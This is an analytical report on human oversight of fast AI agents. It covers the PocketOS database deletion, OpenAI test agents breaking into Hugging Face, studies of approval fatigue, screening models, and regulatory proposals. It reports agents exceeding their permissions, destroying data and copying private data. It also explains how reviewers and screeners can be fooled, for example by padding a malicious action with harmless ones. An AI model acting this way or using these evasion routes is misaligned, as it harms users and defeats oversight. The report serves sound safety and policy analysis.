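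That works out at 2.7 actions a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or 5.3 a minute. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action, two people on duty around the clock could have kept up with the average rate, and three with the rate on the busiest day. In practice the job would have been much harder, because the tests launched tens of thousands of agents and reviewers would first have had to find the ones attacking Hugging Face. A technical command may also take far longer than 30 seconds to understand.

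### The exposure formula applied to both

The two incidents differ on every factor in the exposure formula.

| | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | About 17,600 recovered |
| Exposure window | 9 seconds | About 4.5 days |
| Average harm per action | Very high | Low, since most actions failed |
| What nobody could undo | The disruption to customers | The copying of private data and code |
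| Remedy that fits | A delay or an undo | Prompt detection and a duty to respond |

At PocketOS the action rate made no difference. An agent working a hundred times more slowly would have destroyed the same database when it sent the command. A single action could do so much harm because one key gave access to everything, and how much was permanently lost depended on backups that Crane did not know about.

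At Hugging Face, the time the agents had mattered most. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but the agents had days to try others. The company could replace stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not take back what the agents had copied.

Two incidents can't establish which kind of failure is more common. Both are known in detail because the companies involved published timelines, but an agent that corrupts a spreadsheet unnoticed for months may never be documented that way. Nobody has counted how often agents delete data by mistake compared with people doing the same work. The accounts also come from interested parties. Crane was an angry customer, and Railway and OpenAI were explaining their own failures. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine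 and could redact their report, and OpenAI's own response was outside the scope of their review.

### Did speed matter at Hugging Face?

The agents in the second failure arguably moved fast, although this section calls it slow. According to OpenAI, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face told Fortune that agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders more evidence to interpret. Human hackers might have needed weeks to do the same work, but that is a guess.

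The objection holds for Hugging Face. If the agents had been ten times slower, those 13 hours would have become 130. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran a command on its systems, and by then the slower agents would have been roughly a third of the way through the 130 hours. But a slower attack might have been harder to spot, which would have offset some of the benefit.

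Speed explains much less about what happened at OpenAI. Its staff investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. Slower agents would have given them more time, but they already had time and saw no reason to use it.

Much of the speed also came from the number of agents. At only one action an hour each, the 700 agents would together have taken 700 actions an hour, more than four times the average hourly number that Hugging Face recovered. A speed limit on each agent would therefore have done little unless OpenAI had also limited how many could work together.

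### Detection and a duty to respond

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then stopped the tests, they would have prevented the 12,699 actions recorded from 11 July onwards (72% of the total), including everything the agents did inside Hugging Face.

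This is OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, and it assumes somebody would have acted on the alert. Knight Capital's staff left 97 warning emails unread. OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert and traced it to the right test, but they were not required to stop anything while they were unsure what it meant.

OpenAI has now changed this. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and serious alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June it could continue while they were unsure. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. Hugging Face, which the agents attacked over a weekend, has arranged for serious alerts to reach its staff within minutes on any day.

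The alert of 19 July suggests how much the new rule could help. It came at 12:03, so under the rule staff would have had to pause the tests by about 13:03 unless they had ruled out a problem. They actually began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those two times, at 14:43, agents in OpenAI's own systems began reading 956 stored secrets, such as access keys.

A 30-minute deadline would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds. A 48-hour undo would not have helped Hugging Face much either, because restoring a file does not retrieve a copy someone else has made.

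Pausing also isn't enough if the tests restart too soon. On 5 July OpenAI's staff took the affected service offline. They repaired the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The managers in charge of incident response had not yet understood that agents were communicating with one another. A duty to respond should therefore require someone to explain, before testing restarts, what the agents were doing and why the repair will stop them from doing it again. This would delay some harmless tests, but OpenAI could have waited, since nobody outside the company depended on the results that week.

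## Approval prompts and the attention of reviewers

After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Crane wanted such commands to require a person's confirmation. Many agents already show an approval prompt before an action that could do harm, then wait for an answer, for a week if necessary, so the reviewer has no deadline. Speed still matters because a faster agent makes requests more often, and the same person has to answer them all.

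### What users do with approval prompts

The best evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. A typical prompt shows the next command, which the user can allow or refuse, but it may be hard to tell from the command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not included enough information. Some users switch prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session.

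*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which is stronger evidence of carelessness with prompts, though people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

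Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, long enough to produce many prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, in data from late 2025 and early 2026, that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users.

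| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs unasked | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift among experienced users from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. That is plausible, but few of the interruptions look like safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

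Developers who check code carefully do not necessarily check commands carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. People who hear of more incidents may also use agents more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage. The figures are self-reported.

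### When requests outgrow the reviewer

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses patent offices to show what happens when reviewers have too little time for each case. When a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

An agent that stops and waits for approval cannot overwhelm its reviewer with requests, but its waiting costs money. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each works for five minutes and then asks a question that takes 30 seconds to judge. The reviewer can answer two questions a minute, so each agent gets an answer only once every ten minutes. It works for five of those minutes and spends four and a half in the queue, so the 20 agents together do the work of ten. If the reviewer spends 15 seconds on each question, almost all the time in the queue disappears. The reviewer therefore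 has a strong reason to halve the time spent on each request, even though nobody has set a deadline.

More agents put more pressure on the reviewer, until they reach oversight saturation and cannot properly review any more requests. Hiring more reviewers helps when one organisation runs all the agents. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when agents from several companies interact, no single company's controls cover the whole system. A reviewer may then approve a harmless-looking request whose effect depends on what another company's agent does next.

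The best field data on queues come from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11,429 reviews in 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier parts of the reviewers' records to 13.5 hours in the later parts. A growing backlog could explain the rise, but so could a change in the time of day when agents submitted their work.

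Queues can lengthen even when AI saves time on the average task. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), most tasks become quicker, but a few come back with errors and take far longer. Suppose each task used to take 20 minutes. With AI, nine out of ten take five minutes and the tenth takes two hours. The average falls to 16.5 minutes, but a task that arrives just after the slow one starts has to wait about two hours.

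### Repetition, trust and lost skill

A reviewer with no backlog may still stop reading closely after many harmless requests. In the same code reviews, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later periods. Written comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their last. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible.

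Planting a known error avoids this problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though some of that drop may be because the testers who reached 50 prompts differed from those who didn't. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its own software.

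Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Automation bias may explain some of the rest. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the instruction.

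Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, a result that reflects the prompt more than the volunteers. Another group also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions, and still approved 32.5% despite having this evidence. Some of them may have misread the log, though, and the study had no group that judged the same facts without an agent's proposal, so it cannot isolate the effect of trust in the agent.

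Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators practise less as machines do more, so they are least prepared in the rare cases that need them. The paper adds that careless approvals could make agents worse. If developers train agents on what users approve, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

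The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and does not measure the loss itself. One of the clearest measurements comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations done without AI, covering 1,443 patients in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall, and judging an agent's commands is a different skill, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

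### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some attention, asking about everything may be less safe than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tests this idea by simulation. A guard, meaning software that screens an agent's actions, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person, whose chance of recognising a dangerous action at the *n*th request is:

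**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity), but never below 0.2**

With a capacity of 25 requests, the person catches every danger among the first 25. The chance of catching a danger falls to 60% at the 45th request and to 20% at the 65th, then stays there.

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a day, and one of them, at a random point, is dangerous. One guard requests approval for five of the actions and another for all 300.

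| Requests to the reviewer | How the guard chooses them | Chance of catching the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Everything | 32% |
| 5 | At random | 1.7% |
| 5 | By risk, including the dangerous one 60% of the time | 60% |

The guard that asks for approval five times is safer if those five requests include the dangerous action more than 32% of the time. A guard that can't tell risky actions from safe ones should ask about everything, since even an exhausted reviewer catches some dangerous actions. Five requests are also too few in this model, since the reviewer stays fully reliable for 25 and the guard could use the other 20 for the next most suspicious actions.

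Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest guard asked about 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard asked about everything, 57% got through. With a capacity of 50, the safest guard asked about 72% of the actions. Safety peaks between the extremes because a guard that asks too rarely lets dangerous actions run without review, while one that asks too often wears out the reviewer before a dangerous request comes.

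An attacker could exploit this by adding harmless actions before a malicious one. In the simulation, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Against a guard that sends only 26% of routine actions, the attack doesn't work until the attacker has added about 100.

The peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted the formula to data from real people. Turan alone labelled the actions, and three AI-simulated reviewers who labelled them again agreed only moderately, so what counts as dangerous is uncertain. The best rate of 64% comes from a set in which 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or should have been blocked. Nearly all actions in a normal working day are harmless, so the best rate for ordinary work is probably much lower.

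The formula also overestimates reviewers, because it assumes they catch every dangerous command when fresh, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17%. If a reviewer catches 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, the guard that sends 300 requests catches about 7% of dangerous actions, while the guard that sends five catches at most 17%, however well it selects them. People might read five requests a day more carefully than the testers read theirs, but no study here has tested such a low rate.

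### Ways to protect attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that developers and employers plan for reviewers' limits from the start. Developers could have users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them at risky moments what assumption their approval rests on. They could also group related actions so that people can judge them together, and have software do the checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from a quick approval.

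Some of these measures draw on the same limited reviewer time. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer, attached to each of 300 prompts, adds 100 minutes to the reviewer's day. Such questions make sense only if software first removes most of the prompts.

The paper also proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and tracking how long reviews take. A record of review times would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second denials at once. Planted errors are the better test, because a reviewer can take a long time and still not check carefully, and a quick refusal may be right. Both methods are forms of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could misuse the results to rank staff.

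One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper argues in reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. It also argues that people probably can't adapt as fast as agents improve. Better displays are a more practical answer, and the paper says they help, but they can't give reviewers more time or a reason to care.

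### What fewer prompts miss

Each prompt that software removes is a lost chance to catch a rare, serious error. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

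The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people more careful. They had mostly chosen "ask", and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out bad actions. Some of these approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

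The tiring-reviewer model may partly explain this result. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so removing some would bring no benefit. But the model does not explain why people approved a larger share of the remaining prompts, because in the model a reviewer's care depends only on the number of earlier requests.

Better summaries help reviewers catch unsafe requests but slow them down. Hossain and colleagues tested a display that states the combined effect of an agent's earlier steps and its next one, and links to the evidence. Volunteers who used it approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, less than half the rate with an ordinary prompt. They took about twice as long over each decision (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. At that pace, 300 requests would take about two and three-quarter hours. Each volunteer reviewed only 12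 requests, half of them unsafe, and had little chance to get bored, so the benefit may shrink in daily use. The display's advantage over the plain log was small enough to be chance.

In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps and felt overwhelmed by them. Summaries shortened the lists but could hide mistakes, and a redesigned display raised people's confidence most when they were wrong. Batching requests can also hide mistakes if one click approves everything, as when Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings together. Most of this research uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and people may behave differently when their own files are at stake.

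Automated screening has gone furthest in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. A second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones, and the user gets a prompt only if the agent can't make progress. In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review everything it let through would have raised the total only to 943.

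The screening software did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. That version missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If an agent took 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, such a screener would block about four harmless actions and have about a one-in-six chance of missing the dangerous one. Anthropic says the screener may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Every user also depends on the same screener, so an attacker who finds a command it misses can try that command on all of them.

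In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screener detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated an instruction to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so they can settle the matter if prompted to say whether they want the history overwritten. A tired person can answer that more easily than whether an unfamiliar command is safe.

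## Proposed rules for AI agents

For now, developers and users mostly decide when an AI agent must ask a person before it acts. Legislators and regulators have begun to propose rules. Most of these proposals tie human review to how much harm an action could do, or to whether somebody could undo it. Several mention speed as a concern, but none sets a number of actions per minute above which a person must step in.

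### Article 14 and the stop button

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. Article 14, the main rule on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems, which are certain regulated products, their safety components, and systems for eight sensitive areas such as education and employment. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that pays an office's suppliers normally would not, even though it could lose a lot of money in an afternoon.

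*Article 14*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

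Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not list speed, although a regulator could treat speed as part of the risk. The article requires human approval before an action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article's duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

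*Regulating AI Agents*, by the legal researchers Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control over agents that people may not have. People cannot follow an agent that works at superhuman speed and starts other agents to help it. A kill switch needs a triggering event specified beforehand, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause harm that nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions no such state exists.

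The paper's opening example suggests that the point about triggering events is weaker than it looks. Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000. Nobody would have thought to write a rule about metal cubes, but a rule to stop after losing $200 would have limited the losses anyway. However, a general limit like this only catches harm that shows up in a number somebody is measuring, so it would not catch an agent that forwards a confidential email.

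The paper also describes a gap between the duties of companies that develop agents and those of organisations that use them. Developers must build oversight measures or specify them for the organisation to put in place. The organisation must follow the instructions and assign competent people, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that this clearly obliges anyone to set up a complex oversight system. If a developer recommends that two trained people watch an agent day and night, it is unclear whether a hospital that provides one person during office hours is breaking the law.

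In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, whereas control over agents depends on technical tools such as automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour. The Act does require logs, in a separate article. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the unfinished technical standards for high-risk systems to say how developers of agents can comply with Article 14.

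### Editing a draft and sending a payment

Suppose an agent makes 200 edits to a draft report in ten seconds. Nobody could follow the edits as they happen, and stopping the agent halfway would leave a muddled text. But the word processor keeps the earlier version, which is a safe state. The user can check the edits in 100 minutes, at 30 seconds each, or reject them all with one click. The user keeps control despite the agent's speed, provided that nobody sends or relies on the draft before checking it.

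Suppose an agent pays an $8,000 invoice that turns out to be fraudulent. Pressing the stop button a minute later prevents the next payment but does not bring back the $8,000, and the bank may be unable to recover it. The loss is the same whether the agent prepared the payment in a second or an hour.

Stopping an agent can itself cause a mistake. If the agent halts after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. A safe halt therefore requires a person or other software to compare the agent's records with the bank's before the agent resumes.

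Speed matters more when there are many payments. An agent that pays 200 invoices of $8,000 each in ten seconds has spent $1.6 million before anyone has read the first. A limit of $20,000 a day would stop it after two. The company could also hold every payment for an hour, during which it would be easy to cancel. Suppliers would wait a little longer for their money, and someone would have to check the pending payments every hour.

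Gardhouse and her co-authors are therefore right that a stop button is not enough for actions that nobody can undo. Their argument is less convincing when superhuman speed is the only problem, because a person can review fast work later if it has had no effect yet. Whether an action can be undone also depends partly on how engineers design the system around it, as the hour's delay shows.

### Singapore's two documents

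The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing agents makes human intervention depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under this approach, an agent could edit a draft without asking but would normally have to ask before sending a large payment. Sensitivity covers cases that the other two factors can miss. For example, opening an employee's medical file doesn't change it, but the employer may still want a person to approve it first.

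The companion report adds that an agent can earn more freedom by performing reliably. This is sensible for frequent, minor actions, but a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent makes 300 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, since an agent with that rate would make 300 correct payments in a row about one time in 20. A company that then lets it make 10,000 payments unsupervised might see 100 mistakes.

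Bengio and colleagues want graduated controls that let operators slow an agent, pause it, isolate it from other systems or shut it down, and that the agent cannot tamper with. They would also make whoever runs the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects. The companion report cites a Google Cloud proposal to bundle related actions so that people can undo them together, and a Chinese framework that calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. The Chinese requirement depends on an agent's autonomy rather than its speed, so it could also apply to slow agents.

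Singapore's government has its own framework for companies that use agents, which it launched in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is guidance, not law. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the government agency for information technology and media. It lists "speed and volume" among the risks, because agents may act too quickly for anyone to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. But it recommends human approval for other reasons:

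- high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversibility, as with deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

IMDA's framework deals with speed through automatic controls, such as rate limits and alerts when an agent uses a tool too many times within a set period. Leaving this to software makes sense because it counts actions far better than people do. Under the framework, the system should refuse an action that needs approval if nobody is available to give it.

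One of its case studies shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos, a software company, scores its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos regards the first group as fully reversible and audits a sample later. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it again does not undo the harm from anything the impostor has already read.

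Another case study concerns payments, which IMDA lists as irreversible. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the director of human resources sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The director therefore approves limits for the whole run rather than each salary. This is much less work, but a payment to the wrong employee could still fit under the total and go through unless another check caught it.

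### California's SB 833

California's legislature considered a bill, SB 833, that set a stricter rule for state agencies that run critical infrastructure, such as dams, power and transport. Senator McNerney, the bill's author, argued that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Later versions of the bill were more permissive, as CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows.

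| Version | Main rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | A stated intention to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure | None |
| Later draft | A person approves every plan or action before the system carries it out | Existing critical systems that an immediate pause would destabilise |
| Last version, July 2025 | As above | Periodic review instead, if prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation |

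The last version therefore required prior approval by default but allowed an exception, under which a person still had to monitor the system in real time. The agency's oversight staff would decide when the exception applied.

The earlier exception applied if a pause would destabilise the system. The later one applies if approval would merely disrupt the system's operation, which is true of almost any system that acts often. An agency could easily show that approving each change is disruptive when software adjusts a thousand traffic signals every 90 seconds, but approval would disrupt very little if the software opened a dam's gates twice a week. In practice, faster systems would have escaped prior approval more easily, regardless of how much damage they could do.

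The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none in June 2025, and an Assembly committee approved it by 15 to none the next month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Assembly's Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it did not become law.

### A federal kill switch and six cyber agencies

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. Developers would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend, or shut down their AI systems, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the bill would also set up a graduated response to incidents and require companies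 to report them and preserve the evidence.

Another article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists possible triggers for a shutdown order, including at least ten deaths, economic damage of at least $100 million, an AI system's attempts to conceal its abilities or evade shutdown, and loss of control. None of these triggers depends on how fast the system acts. According to the office, the bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, and ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

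A government order might help with a failure that lasts for days, but it could not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. The secretary would also have to consult two other senior officials and first know which company's system was responsible. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself took nine days after the break-in to work that out. The death and damage triggers would come too late for the people already harmed. The triggers for evading shutdown and losing control are more useful because they could apply earlier, although officials would probably depend on the developer to report the behaviour.

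In joint guidance from May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency, according to the website of TinyFish, a technology company. The agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions, Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which is the guidance itself, also suggests that organisations consider simplifying or dropping low-value repetitive work before they hand it to an agent.

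### The action envelope in cyber defence

Cyber defence is a hard case for prior approval because an attack continues while the defender waits for a decision. Suppose an infected laptop starts copying a company's files to an outside address at 3 a.m., at 50 megabytes a second. If an engineer on call takes 20 minutes to wake up, log in and disconnect it, the attacker gets 60 gigabytes. An agent that disconnects it within two seconds limits the loss to 100 megabytes. If the alarm is false, an employee loses the use of a laptop for a while.

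*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an action envelope for such cases. An accountable person decides in advance which actions the agent may take immediately and within what limits. An action should qualify only if someone can undo it soon enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. People then audit a sample of what the agent did. Any action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the agent may not take it.

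The company with the infected laptop might set its envelope like this:

| Action | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a staff laptop for up to an hour | Act at once, on at most ten laptops an hour | Easy to reconnect |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Act at once | The block expires by itself |
| Disconnect the server that takes customers' orders | Wait for an engineer | Nobody has tested an automatic way to restore it |
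| Erase an infected laptop | Nothing | The loss may be permanent, and a disconnected laptop can wait |
| Change these limits | Nothing | The accountable person decides |

At 3 a.m. the agent disconnects the laptop and records why. The next morning an engineer reads the record, checks the laptop and either cleans or reconnects it. If the audit shows that three of the week's ten disconnections were mistakes, the accountable person can lower the hourly limit or require stronger evidence before the agent acts. If engineers later build and test a way to restore the order server automatically, the company could move that action into the envelope too.

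Ghanem's scheme comes closer than any of the official rules to a test of speed. It compares how long a decision remains useful with how long a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for review, prior approval is impossible, and the organisation must choose between an envelope and leaving the action to people. Even then, the agent may act only if the action is reversible or an independent check can verify it. Accepting a check in place of reversibility makes the detailed rule looser than the basic idea, because it could let an agent take an irreversible action that has passed a check.

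### How an envelope can fail

The limits may be too wide, because people annoyed by waiting for approval keep pressing to let the agent do more. An attacker can also exploit wide limits by faking signs of infection. If the agent may disconnect 500 laptops an hour instead of ten, the attacker can use the company's own defences to close the office. Citigroup's trading limits in 2022 were also too wide, though no attacker was involved.

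Actions that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. For example, an agent might be allowed to read error logs, write support tickets and share tickets with an outside supplier. If a log contains a customer's password, the agent could copy the log into a ticket and send it to the supplier without breaking any rule. Bengio and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that incidents may come from "the specific order and combination of tool calls". The company could forbid the agent from sending out anything that came from a log, but someone would have to anticipate that combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new tool.

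Many agents can also together cause harm that no single agent could. If 200 companies use the same defence agent and a false warning lists the address of a payment service, all 200 may block that address within seconds. Each company has blocked one address for an hour, as its agent's envelope allows, but the payment service is cut off from 200 customers at once. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes limits on how many agents may run together. These limits work within one organisation, but no company can see or limit the total across all 200. The Bank of England is studying this problem for trading agents.

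Audits may miss the agent's mistakes as well, especially if another AI model does the auditing. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

**coincident-failure ratio = share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses**

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its actions wrong, and a checker misses 10% of planted errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of all actions are errors that slip through. But if they learned from similar data and the checker misses 40% of the agent's own errors, the ratio between the two miss rates is 4, and 4% of all actions are errors that slip through. Buying the checker from another company may not help much if both companies trained their models on the same public code. Ghanem makes the broader claim that AI systems that build, defend and test software tend to fail together, but presents it as a hypothesis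 that nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

### Is prior approval worth the cost?

One argument against requiring human approval for every action is the cost of reviewers' time. If a security agent sorts 5,000 alerts a night and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take almost 42 hours. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that this kind of oversight can remove the main benefit of using an agent, its ability to work without help. It can also remove other abilities that people value. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working with no human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real programs. This is good evidence for letting agents search for flaws unsupervised, but weaker evidence for letting them change live systems, since a person could approve each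 repair after the search.

Ghanem also argues that when there are many actions, checking a sample within a good envelope catches more mistakes than asking for approval every time, because tired people approve almost anything. Data from Anthropic's testers only partly support this. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are harmful. At those rates, a reviewer who approves each action would catch about 0.6 of the ten on average and spend more than eight hours doing it. An auditor who checks a random 50 without missing anything would find 0.5 on average, in 25 minutes. The audit finds about as many in a twentieth of the time. But it finds harmful actions only after they happen, when approval could have prevented them, so the comparison favours audits only for actions that someone can still undo.

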